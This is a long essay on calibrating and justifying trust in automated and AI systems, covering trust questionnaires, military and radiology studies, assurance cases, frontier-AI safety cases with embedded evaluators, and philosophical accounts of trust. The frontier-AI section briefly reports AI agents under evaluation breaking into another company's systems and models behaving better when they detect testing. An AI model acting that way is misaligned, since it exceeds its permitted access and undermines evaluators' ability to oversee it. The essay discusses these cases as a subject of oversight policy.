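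People's ratings of a system often don't match how they use it. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* describes a study by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people's estimates of an aid's reliability did not match their use of it. Schmitt and colleagues found a similar gap when people answered comprehension questions with help from a chatbot, and called it the "trust reliance paradox." Other researchers have found that ratings and behavior are closely related. *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* reports that trust and reliance generally rise together, but that the strength of the link varies widely.

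Workload, risk and the available alternatives also influence reliance, so this is less of a paradox than the name suggests. Reliance is more urgent to measure for someone who wants to prevent accidents today. The attitude becomes important when conditions change, since an officer who accepted the machine's advice only because she was busy may stop when the queue clears. Razin and Alexander recommend combining the methods to learn whether people consciously trust a system and whether they act as if they do.

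The questionnaires vary in quality. Razin and Feigh (2023), in *Converging Measures and an Emergent Model*, reviewed the most cited and best validated of the more than 60 that the field has produced. They checked each one's reliability and validity, and mapped terms from one questionnaire onto those in another. They found that validation was patchy. Researchers tended to keep using a familiar questionnaire or write a new one, which made studies hard to compare.

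They also check internal consistency, which is how closely a person's answers to several questions about the same thing agree. The usual statistic, Cronbach's alpha, normally runs from 0 to 1. Razin and Feigh want at least 0.7 for an experimental scale and 0.8 for an established one, but less than 0.95, because above that the questions are close to duplicates. A high score does not establish that a questionnaire measures trust, since answers to ten questions about whether the machine seems pleasant could also agree closely.

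Razin and Feigh nevertheless argue that the better questionnaires are converging on a common structure, which Razin and Alexander summarize as expectations about whether a system is competent, will keep to acceptable norms, and supports the person's goals. That would be useful progress, but a tester who agreed with others about the parts of trust would still have to work out how much trust a particular machine deserves.

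A person's general tendency to trust is also a poor guide to misuse. Lee and See describe an experiment by Singh and colleagues with people who scored high or low on a scale of complacency toward automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, high scorers detected 53.4 percent of its failures and low scorers detected 18.7 percent, the opposite of what one would expect.

### The Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation

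The Pentagon launched the Center for Calibrated Trust Measurement and Evaluation in 2023 with Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute to try to turn this research into standards. The Potomac Officers Club, a membership organization for government-contracting executives, put the center's funding at about $20 million. Carnegie Mellon University's *SEI and DOD Center To Ensure Trustworthiness in AI Systems* (2024) reported that no established standards existed for testing and measuring calibrated trust in AI. The center planned to develop them over several years.

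Mezzacappa and colleagues, from the Army laboratory that worked on AI-enabled weapons for the center, collected data from 114 soldiers at six events. These ranged from a tabletop wargame and a virtual battlefield to exercises with simulated munitions and live firing. The weapons included armed drones and a four-legged robot that carries a gun. The researchers filmed and recorded soldiers as they planned and fought, ran focus groups, and spent a month embedded with troops who were receiving new equipment.

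Mezzacappa and colleagues wrote a new questionnaire because existing ones came mainly from studies of civilians or inexperienced military personnel. It let soldiers compare the machine with a "battle buddy" at tasks such as providing covering fire and avoiding shooting their own side. The team then ran a factor analysis, which looks for groups of questions whose answers rise and fall together, and found four groups. One concerned whether the machine worked and followed the mission plan, another whether it was negligent or dangerous, and a third how it compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, because its questions were favorable to trust but counted negatively in the model. The team concluded that this version of the questionnaire might not clearly measure trust, partly because some questions were confusing, including some that combined two things in one question.

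The live-fire event came closest to testing calibration directly. Eighteen soldiers used drones to drop training rounds, in three groups that had different levels of success, so the researchers could in principle see whether trust followed performance. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken. The gun-carrying robot also malfunctioned, and only four of the six soldiers assigned to it completed a round of practice. Mezzacappa and colleagues called the broken drones an important data point on trust, which seems fair.

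Their 2025 paper describes methods more than results. It does not report whether the soldiers' trust matched the weapons' performance, and full interpretation of the data awaits future funding. *CaTE guidebook publication details and scope* (2026), a third party's research note, says the center also published a guidebook on developing and testing autonomous weapons in April 2025. *Secure, Robust and Scalable AI/Autonomy*, an undated set of slides from the Pentagon's research office, OUSD(R&E), lists the center among projects the office would support and expand "as funding allows," but it is unclear whether the money came.

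### Breast screening

Breast screening offers evidence from ordinary practice on a scale few military tests could match. From around 2000, many American radiologists used computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, the X-ray images used in screening. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman et al., 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with the software and 130,000 read without it. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per thousand mammograms either way. With the software, they caught 85.3 percent of the cancers present, compared with 87.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

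The study also included 107 radiologists who had worked both with and without the software. They caught 83.3 percent of cancers with it and 89.6 percent without it. The software only added marks to images the radiologists could already see, so the drop is hard to explain without considering how they used it. They may have relaxed about unmarked areas, which would be misuse. They may also have learned to dismiss the marks, because cancer is so rare in screening that nearly all the marks were false. The study was observational and did not measure trust, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

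Newer software has done much better in a randomized trial in Sweden, where two radiologists usually read every mammogram. Researchers assigned about 106,000 women either to this double reading or to screening with AI support. The AI scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist read those with lower scores, two read those with the highest, and the radiologists could see the AI's marks on suspicious images.

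Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening with AI support detected 6.4 cancers per thousand women, against 5.0 with ordinary double reading, with about the same rate of false positives. Radiologists also carried out 44 percent fewer readings. Detecting more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm, so the trial's researchers also counted interval cancers, which come to light between screening rounds. Gommers and colleagues reported in 2026 that there were 1.55 interval cancers per thousand women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results showed that the new procedure was not meaningfully worse. Screening caught 80.5 percent of cancers with AI support and 73.8 percent without.

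The whole improvement cannot be attributed to better-calibrated trust, because the newer software is more capable and the American and Swedish programs differ in many other ways. But the Swedish trial also changed the procedure. Each radiologist still had to judge the AI's marks, but individual radiologists no longer decided which images needed the most attention. This resembles a rule that the coast guard officer may use the camera only in clear weather. Both studies measured how well people and software performed together, which cannot be inferred from the software's accuracy alone.

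### Who knows how much trust is right?

Matching trust to trustworthiness requires knowing how trustworthy the system is. The coast guard example supplied the figures of 90 and 60 percent, but in practice, as MITRE concedes, trustworthiness may be hard to observe or measure, and it becomes harder to assess as systems grow more complex. Without a measure of trustworthiness, a researcher can show that training changed an operator's trust, but not that it made her trust more accurate.

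Human-factors researchers can reply that operators learn from feedback. Razin and Alexander describe a progression in which people start with expectations from their culture, refine them using a product's brand and reputation, and finally calibrate their trust through experience. The officer doesn't need a certified accuracy for fog if she can find out later what each vessel was. If she is right 75 percent of the time, a machine that is right 60 percent of the time has only about a 4 percent chance of scoring above her 75 percent over 30 foggy cases, so she could learn the right policy within a few weeks.

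This works because the machine fails often and she finds out about it. A radiologist who misses a cancer may not hear of it for a year or more, if ever. Rare failures are even harder to learn from. If a machine fails disastrously once in 10,000 cases, an operator who has watched 1,000 cases has about a 90 percent chance of having seen no disaster, and her growing trust will feel justified. Patriot missile crews had a record of successful intercepts before their system shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. When software learns or receives updates, the operator's experience may also be with a version no longer in use.

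Developers can make feedback safer by limiting what a new system may do. MITRE recommends matching a system's authority to the trustworthiness it has demonstrated, and compares this to the rules for twin-engine airliners. As confidence in an engine's reliability grows, regulators let airlines fly farther from the nearest emergency landing airport. Engines fail too rarely for a pilot to learn their reliability from her own flights, so the evidence comes from the records of many aircraft, and the regulator decides when it is good enough.

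## The case for giving evidence to a responsible authority

Officials who decide how far a twin-engine airliner may fly from an airport need enough evidence to give permission and to defend it afterward. They don't have to feel any trust in its engines. Tate builds his proposal around people in that position. He agrees that operators' attitudes affect how well a system works. But a system that deserves trust, and has its users' trust, can still go unused because no authority knows enough to permit its use.

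### What the authority needs to know

Under Tate's conditions for trustworthiness, the machine must dependably do its job and do nothing undesirable, and the people who work with it must dependably use it correctly. Without the condition about people, a developer could blame every accident on someone who misused the machine. Suppose a taxi company's remote operators give good advice when one car is waiting but approve almost anything when ten are. The service is then untrustworthy at that level of staffing, even if nothing is wrong with the cars. An authority therefore has to examine rosters, screens and training as well as software. Tate also warns that developers can't usually repair a bad division of work after release by changing the training or the interface, because the machine's share of the work is already set by its hardware and code. On this point he is closer to the engineers who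 devised the Trust V than his attack on "built-in" trust suggests.

Tate uses "assurance" to mean enough justified confidence for an authority to permit a system's use. It depends on whose trust is needed, how much confidence that party requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the evidence justifies in the intended context. A developer whose evidence falls short can run more tests or ask for permission for a more limited use. Daytime service at 25 miles an hour puts less at stake than night service on freeways, so the authority can reasonably accept weaker evidence for it. A system can also suddenly lose assurance without any change in the machine, for instance if someone discovers that a contractor invented the test records.

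Authorities rarely give permission all at once. Tate describes a series of decisions, each with its own implied argument that the system is ready for the next step. An officer who releases a vehicle onto a test range needs to know that it will stay inside the fence, but certifying it for public roads requires an official to know much more.

The purpose of test and evaluation is then to produce the evidence that completes those arguments. Tate would replace general requests for explanations, transparency and trust with a requirement that developers state, for each stakeholder, the claim, the argument, the evidence and the level of confidence needed. This would show which claims lack tests and which tests could be cut because they support no claim. A feature that explains a machine's behavior is worth having if it improves how operators rely on the machine or strengthens someone's confidence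 in a claim.

### How an assurance case works

Developers set out this reasoning in an assurance case, which has a claim, evidence and an argument. The claim must be specific enough that a result could contradict it, so "the taxi is safe" is too vague. The evidence consists of test results, operating records and analyses. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim. It is the part people most often leave out, but without it even thousands of test reports are not an assurance case.

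Safety engineers have used the method for decades under the name "safety case". *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Tate notes that several international standards bodies have since adopted assurance cases for trustworthiness more broadly. He thinks autonomy makes this broader scope necessary because safety, security, reliability and usefulness all depend on one another in a self-driving car, whereas different specialists can examine a toaster's safety and performance separately.

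Razin and Alexander point out that testers can't always gather evidence on every scenario an AI system might meet, so developers must also argue that they have accounted for the remaining risks and can manage them. A case is most likely to go wrong in this part of the argument.

Engineers call a doubt that would defeat a case a *defeater*, and they look for three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as a rise in injuries to cyclists. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as a company's crash log that omits minor collisions. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think the evidence doesn't support the claim, even if the evidence is accurate. For example, a perfect driving record in July is weak evidence of safety on ice.

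### A small case for the driverless taxi

Suppose a company asks a state regulator for permission to run 200 driverless taxis in one city district, on streets with speed limits up to 35 miles an hour and never in heavy rain. It has already driven two million miles there with safety drivers, employees who sit at the wheel and take over when they see danger. The company's main claim is that its taxis will have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the district. It supports this with a further claim for each of Tate's conditions.

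| Claim | Evidence | Argument | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| The taxis do their job. | They completed 98 percent of 400,000 trips lawfully and at the right address. | The trips covered every street and hour in the application. | Staff may have chosen easy trips. |
| The taxis avoid harm. | They had 1 injury crash in two million miles, where human drivers would have had about 6. | The comparison uses the same streets and hours. | Safety drivers may have prevented crashes. |
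| Remote operators use the taxis correctly. | They gave correct advice on 291 of 300 simulated requests. | The simulation copied real requests at the planned staffing. | Operators may do worse when many cars call at once. |

The crash record makes the taxis look safer than the evidence supports, because safety drivers took over more than 40 times. The company's engineers simulate what would have happened otherwise and find that someone would have been hurt in three cases. Adding those cases brings the count to four crashes. Taxis only as safe as human drivers would do that well about 29 percent of the time, compared with about 2 percent for the uncorrected record, so the regulator should refuse.

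The company drives another four million miles without changing the software. Its corrected count is now 8 crashes in six million miles, where human drivers would have had about 18. If the software were no safer than human drivers, a count that low would occur less than 1 percent of the time, and the regulator decides this is enough evidence.

The company also repeats the operator simulation with three times as many requests, as might happen in a power cut, and the share of correct advice falls from 97 to 84 percent. It then narrows its claim by committing to pull cars off the road whenever requests exceed what the operators on duty can handle. The regulator writes that commitment into the permit.

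The city's fire chief would get little from this case. She has to plan how crews will reach emergencies on streets full of these taxis, so she cares about whether the taxis will delay a crew. The company can rebuild its case for her from the same test program, but it has to use the results differently.

| Test result | Use in the regulator's case | Use in the fire chief's case |
|---|---|---|
| 8 injury crashes in six million miles, after correction | The main evidence of safety | Background, since it shows nothing about blocked streets |
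| 1,200 unplanned stops of more than two minutes, none causing an injury | Evidence that a confused taxi fails safely | The main evidence against the claim |
| 97 percent correct advice from remote operators | Evidence that operators use the taxis correctly | Weak evidence, because the requests came from cars and not from firefighters |

If each taxi drives 100 miles a day, the fleet will cover six million miles in 300 days, and the fire chief can expect about four of those long stops a day. Having cars stop whenever they are unsure strengthens the company's case to the regulator but weakens its case to her. To persuade her, the company would have to sort the stops by street and show how few were on the routes that fire engines use.

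Tate's condition about people also applies to a different group, because firefighters now have to use the taxi correctly, either by getting it to move or by moving it themselves. The company has never tested whether they can. Reanalyzing the existing results can't show this, so answering the question will take a new trial that times fire crews.

Some audiences accept evidence that an engineer would reject. When American Airlines returned the Boeing 737 Max to service, it publicized that the first flight carried the airline's president, the captain's wife and the first officer's mother. Tate observes that this was irrelevant to regulators but that the public might well take it into account. The pilots' relatives had presumably not inspected the flight-control software, but the choice of passengers does show that the airline was confident, which is some evidence that the plane was safe if the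 airline had good reasons.

### Permission that grows with the record

A regulator can grant partial permission and extend it step by step. The rules for twin-engine airliners, which MITRE offers as a precedent for autonomous systems, show what each extension requires.

From 1953, US regulators generally kept twin-engine airliners within 60 minutes of a suitable airport, measured at single-engine flying speed. Jet engines proved far more reliable than the piston engines of 1953, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) began to approve routes up to 120 minutes from an airport in 1985 and up to 180 in 1988. An airline normally needed a year's experience with an aircraft and engine to get approval for 120 minutes, and another year at 120 to get approval for 180. The FAA also looked for an engine shutdown rate across the world's fleet of no more than about 0.05 in-flight shutdowns per 1,000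 engine hours for 120 minutes, and about 0.02 for 180.

Suppose one engine stops at the point on the route farthest from an airport. At the rate for 120 minutes, the chance that the other will stop during a two-hour diversion is 1 in 10,000. At the stricter rate, the chance over a three-hour diversion is about 1 in 17,000. Airlines could therefore fly much longer routes across the ocean with a lower risk of losing the second engine on the way to an airport.

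The calculation assumes that the two engines fail independently, but they may not. A mechanic could cause both to fail by making the same mistake on each. The FAA therefore limits identical maintenance on both engines by the same person, and it requires an airline whose engines shut down too often to look for common causes and report to the agency.

A taxi company could expand in similar steps, from 200 cars on slow streets to 1,000 cars and then to freeways. An engine does much the same work three hours from land as it does one hour from land, so its record carries over. A taxi entering a freeway, however, has to handle lane closures at 65 miles an hour, which it never did downtown. Its record on city streets is good evidence for adding more cars there but rather poor evidence for freeways, so each new kind of road needs its own tests. Software updates cause a similar problem, since the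 record may belong to a version the company has replaced.

Regulators can also accept other evidence in place of a long record. When the Boeing 777 entered service in 1995, it was already approved to fly up to 180 minutes from a diversion airport, after an unusually demanding test program. Regulators who can expand a permission must also be able to narrow it, as California did when it ordered Waymo's cars off the freeways.

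### From "trust" to "justified confidence"

By the time Tate published his paper in 2021, some official bodies were already moving toward this language. The US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had set up to advise on AI and defense, issued its final report that March. The commission titled the chapter on making AI systems dependable "Establishing Justified Confidence in AI Systems." It wanted the government to earn that confidence through research, better teaming between people and machines, and a stronger testing system.

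"Justified" is an improvement, because anyone who uses the phrase has to produce a justification. But the commission still did not distinguish between the parties. It warned that if AI systems did not work as designed, leaders would not adopt them, operators would not use them, Congress would not fund them and the American people would not support them. Each of these four parties makes a different decision and would need a different case. The commission also kept using the word "trust". Razin and Alexander count 132 mentions of it in the final report, applied to users, managers, the public, hardware and networks, among other things. They also report that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy for responsible AI again made trust the goal, this time that of warfighters, leaders and the American people.

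Britain's Ministry of Defence preferred the word "dependable". Its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, required AI-enabled systems to be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure. Its 2024 directive on dependable AI required defense organizations to name senior officers responsible for their AI, which answers Tate's first question of who has to be confident. British defense also had long, and sometimes terrible, experience of asking developers for safety cases.

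### The case as advocacy

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air. All 14 people aboard died. BAE Systems had prepared a safety case for the Nimrod over the previous few years. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led an independent review of the loss, reported in 2009 that the safety case had missed the key dangers. The people who worked on it assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and they treated the safety case largely as paperwork. BAE Systems had left about 40 percent of the hazards open and did not make this clear to its customer.

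Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT who studies accidents, thinks the method makes this kind of failure more likely. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who set out to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. Reviewers are prone to it too, because a reader following someone else's argument tends to check its steps and overlook what is missing. Leveson wants engineers to try to show that the system is *unsafe*. She also pointed out that there was little evidence that safety cases make anything safer.

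This is a serious problem for Tate, because a good assurance case and a merely persuasive one can look the same to a busy official. In the taxi example, the company could have ended its case at one crash in two million miles, and the regulator would have seen a clear claim, true evidence and a respectable calculation.

Defenders of assurance cases usually reply that somebody independent should review them. The Nimrod case had an independent adviser, the defense company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had signed off the work without examining it properly. Besides formal independence, a reviewer needs time, expertise, access to the underlying evidence, and a realistic chance of keeping the role after refusing to sign.

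Another reply builds Leveson's advice into the method. John Goodenough and colleagues at the Software Engineering Institute proposed that authors list every reason they can find to doubt a claim, then try to eliminate each one. Confidence comes from eliminating doubts, and any that remain stay in the document for the authority to see. The company's second look at its safety drivers is an example. This seems to me the better reply, though the method can't address doubts that nobody has thought of.

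Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, and he proposed calling them "risk cases" so that writers would start from the dangers. But he also blamed the loss on leadership, culture and priorities, which renaming the document would do little to change.

### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, took up the method late. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy, and recommended safety cases as one way to do so. The idea became urgent in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

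On September 28, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which calls for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. In reinforcement learning, developers train a model by rewarding it for successful results. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

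The review procedure answers part of Leveson's criticism. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that someone from another team writes a dissent report on each safety case, looking for flaws and giving a separate risk estimate. The training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any of them can veto the run. If someone finds a new problem that could invalidate the case, such as a security hole, OpenAI is supposed to pause every run it affects. Auditors are supposed to get enough access to check the case.

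OpenAI also recognized that a model, unlike an aircraft engine, may notice that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would, which undermines the results. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should track how often this happens and set thresholds that block a run. The newspaper adds that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of finished models inside or outside the company.

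The blogger thezvi wrote in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan might not be enough but would be far ahead of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out in full. OpenAI has carried out some of the plan. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, the company stated that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model advances to the next stage.

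However, the dissenter, the training team and the leaders with vetoes all work for OpenAI, so much depends on what happens to people who object there. David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports OpenAI published with its major launches, resigned this autumn. *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, by thezvi, quotes his resignation essay, in which he argued that people need to look beyond specific rules and laws to the culture of the companies. Haddon-Cave had reached much the same view of the Nimrod.

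### The outside evaluators

In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to giving independent evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access." The Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, and that Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators had mostly tested finished models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo Research sells evaluation services, so it stands to gain from this conclusion, but the argument fits Tate's point that each decision along the way needs its own evidence.

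Anthropic acted first, announcing on October 15 that six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had company hardware, office space and tools broadly like those of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that METR may publish without prior approval, subject to limited redactions. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that METR may state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what Anthropic removed. Anthropic also said that an evaluator needs expertise, independence, sufficient access and freedom to publish, and QinetiQ's work on the Nimrod would not have met all of these requirements.

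Six people may not be enough. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, who expects them to spend most of their capacity keeping up with the reading. He would treat the arrangement as a pilot.

OpenAI's version is narrower. On November 16, it named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could covertly work against their developers. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce has six weeks to examine the quality of OpenAI's alignment evaluations, which test whether models behave as their developers intend. It will also see safety case documents. Goodfire will analyze the internal workings of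 models, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers.

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the projects but argues that they fall well short of Altman's promise, and that none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, objected that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which staff they may interview. The magazine's parent organization is suing OpenAI for copyright violations, but others have made similar complaints, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired.

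In Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. The first claim is true, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a joint standards body for early 2027.

Apollo can publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential. It lets readers see which doubts remain open, information that the Nimrod's customer didn't get.

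METR's earlier reviews suggest that outsiders can add useful information even when they agree with a company's conclusion. According to thezvi in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, METR questioned the methodology of a risk report but agreed that the risk was low. An authority would want to know both, because a poor method that gave the right answer this year may not do so next year.

The voluntary accord that six technology companies signed at the White House on September 29 goes further on paper, covering internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying that the November assessments support its commitments under the accord. But four studies of particular models and tests are not an audit of a company's controls, and the accord has no legal force.

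Tate's definition requires an authority that can permit or refuse. METR can publish a damning report on Anthropic, but it can't stop a training run, and at OpenAI the company's own leaders hold the vetoes. But in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements and endorsed four California bills, including one to designate qualified independent assessors and another to set standards of independence for AI auditors. Anthropic compares METR's role to that of the examiners whom regulators place inside the largest banks, but those examiners work for agencies that can order a bank to change what it is doing.

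## The case that people and institutions are trusted, not machines

Some philosophers think a passenger can rely on a driverless taxi but can properly trust only the people and institutions that build it, run it and answer for it. In their view, trust in autonomous systems should work like trust in banks. Few customers read an examiner's report, but they leave their money in the bank partly because they believe somebody competent checks the bank and can act on the findings.

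### The argument from betrayal

Philosophers use "reliance" a little more broadly than engineers do, to cover counting on something as well as acting on it. Many of them take the contrast between reliance and trust from *Trust and Antitrust*, a 1986 article by the moral philosopher Annette Baier. In her example, people may have to keep buying food from the local shop even after someone has poisoned some of it. They can rely on security guards to frighten off the next poisoner, but they no longer trust their fellow shoppers. For Baier, trusting people means relying on their good will, not just on their habits or fears. Immanuel Kant's neighbors, for example, told the time by his regular habits. They might have been disappointed if he had slept in one day, but he would not have let them down.

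The argument about machines builds on this contrast in five steps.

1. People can rely on something without trusting it.
2. Someone who breaks a person's trust can betray that person. Something the person merely relied on can only disappoint.
3. Betrayal requires a trustee that is capable of good will or of commitments.
4. Machines are capable of neither.
5. People can therefore rely on machines but cannot trust them.

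The third step has two versions, Baier's about good will and the philosopher Katherine Hawley's about commitments. Donati (2024), in *Trust, trustworthiness and the moral dimension in human-AI interactions narrative*, quotes Hawley's example of a glass vase. If a friend agrees to look after the vase and carelessly breaks it, the owner may feel betrayed and want an apology. If a shelf collapses under it, she will be upset, but it would be odd to demand an apology from the shelf. The two versions can give different answers. For example, a surgeon who dislikes her patient may have little good will toward him but still operate carefully because she has committed to it.

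The second step is often overstated. Baier wrote that people who trust others can be "betrayed, or at least let down," and *Betrayal, Trust and Loyalty* criticizes most later writers for ignoring the second half of the phrase. A friend who forgets to pick someone up from the airport has let that person down, but "betrayal" is a strong word for it.

The argument that only people and institutions are trusted has to rest on what machines lack, because people can feel let down by a machine too. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) discusses a robot chauffeur, imagined by the philosopher Herman Tavani, that refuses to run a red light while he is rushing his wife to hospital. Tavani feels let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to say the robot betrayed him, because its programming left it no choice. Machines may therefore look like better candidates for trust if trust requires only that the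 trusted party can let someone down. In Baier's sense, however, the robot didn't let Tavani down either, because he never had its good will to depend on.

### Where the trust should go instead

Ryan breaks trust between people into five parts. The trusting party is confident that the other will do something, believes the other is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if it doesn't happen. The trusting party may also feel betrayed, and has some belief about the other's motive. AI can meet the first three parts but not the last two, because it has no feelings toward anyone and nobody can hold it morally responsible.

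Some theorists stop at the first three and call the result "rational" trust. Ryan says this is only reliance, and borrows the example of a sexist employer who treats his female staff well because he fears legal sanctions. They can predict his behavior accurately, but they'd be unwise to trust him. By this standard, much of what human-factors researchers measure in operators is also reliance, even if their questionnaires call it trust.

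Ryan criticized the European Commission's expert group on AI for saying in its 2019 guidelines that the technology itself should be trustworthy, along with everyone involved with it. He would replace "trustworthy AI" with "reliable AI" and place trust in the organizations that develop and use AI, and in the individuals who work there. An eBay bidder relies on the site's software to process the payment but trusts the company to deal with swindlers. Ryan also worries that calling a machine trustworthy lets its makers shift blame onto it.

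Air Canada tried something similar in a case that a British Columbia tribunal decided in 2024. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a grieving customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. The airline refused to pay and, as the tribunal understood its defense, suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to compensate him.

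Hatherley argues in *Limits of Trust in Medical AI* that patients can trust human clinicians but can only rely on AI. A burglar who has watched a homeowner leave at nine every Monday relies on her to do it again, but he doesn't trust her the way a patient in chronic pain trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Hatherley fears that if AI becomes better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to it, and patients will end up depending on something they can't trust. But a patient could still trust her doctor to notice when the AI's advice doesn't fit her case, much as she trusts him to interpret a blood test. That requires the doctor to recognize when the AI is wrong, which the breast-screening studies suggest is difficult.

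In *No One Should Trust AI*, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson describes AI as a set of software development techniques that people should use to make themselves and their institutions more trustworthy. Her summary of the essay in *Posts in 2018* (Bryson, 2018) argues that if developers build AI for accountability, people will know who is at fault and won't need trust. That seems too strong. Knowing whom to sue may make a company more careful, but a passenger still risks injury or death before anyone is at fault. Afterward she needs an honest investigator and a working court, so accountability moves some of her trust to those institutions.

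All of these writers have to explain why their argument doesn't also rule out trust in companies, since a taxi company has no feelings either. Baier counted firms and nations among those who can be trusted, but Ryan reports that philosophers disagree about whether people trust an organization itself or only the people in it. The version of the argument about commitments handles companies better than the version about good will. Unlike the car, a company can sign a permit, apologize, pay compensation and lose its license, even after the employees who made the promise have left.

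The same version also holds up better as AI improves. Ryan wrote only about narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, and today's general-purpose models do far more. They can generate a promise to arrange a customer's refund. Philosophers may argue for years about whether anything in these models resembles good will, but at present a person or company has to honor that promise.

### Three replies

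In *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude* (2022), C. Thi Nguyen describes a kind of trust as a state of mind in which the trusting party has stopped questioning whether something will do its part. A climber trusts her rope in this sense when she puts her weight on it and thinks about the next hold. Nguyen accepts that people also trust one another in richer ways, but he thinks the unquestioning kind explains why people can feel something like betrayal when an object fails them, because they had made it part of how they act.

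Nguyen's account describes something real that "mere reliance" leaves out. A remote operator who checks every plan against the camera feed relies on the car. An operator who has stopped checking trusts it in Nguyen's sense, and she is the one human-factors researchers worry about. But the account includes no one who owes her anything. If the rope snaps, the climber can complain only to people, such as the manufacturer or whoever stored it in the sun.

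Mona Simion and Christoph Kelp (2023) keep the idea of obligation but separate it from character. Donati reports that they define trustworthiness as a disposition to meet one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its function, which may be what its designers intended or the reliable performance that keeps people using it. This explains why different systems need different virtues. A system that scores credit applications may need to explain a refusal, while one that reads scans may not need to explain itself to patients who couldn't follow it.

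Simion and Kelp's definition is useful and comes close to the engineers' question of whether a system dependably does its job, but it changes the meaning of "obligation". A heart that stops has failed to do what hearts are supposed to do, yet nobody blames it. The definition also depends on whose purposes set the function. Slot-machine software that keeps people gambling may do exactly what its designers intended, and do it so well that casinos keep buying it, without giving gamblers any reason to trust it with their savings. Someone still has to ask whether the function is a good one.

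Zanotti, Petrolo and Chiffi, whom Donati also discusses, give the most modest reply. They treat trust between people and trust in AI as two distinct notions with a common core. Both rest on reliability, have an ethical dimension, and matter when people are vulnerable and can't be certain. For AI, the ethical dimension covers properties such as fairness and transparency, which they distinguish from technical performance such as accuracy.

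Donati agrees, and adds that artificial agents fall somewhere between persons and inanimate objects because a driverless car, unlike a bookshelf, may have to "choose" which of two pedestrians to endanger. She anticipates the objection that a landmine also kills people but is not a candidate for trust, and answers that an autonomous weapon assesses a situation before it acts.

Donati is right that more is at stake with a car than with a bookshelf, but that doesn't show that people trust the car itself. She herself says that developers must put ethical principles into the software. In *Trustworthy humans and machines*, Degli-Esposti and Arroyo distinguish dependability, which is about applying a policy, from trustworthiness, which is about writing one. A car can dependably leave cyclists five feet of room, but people chose that distance, and cyclists have to trust those people to have considered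 them.

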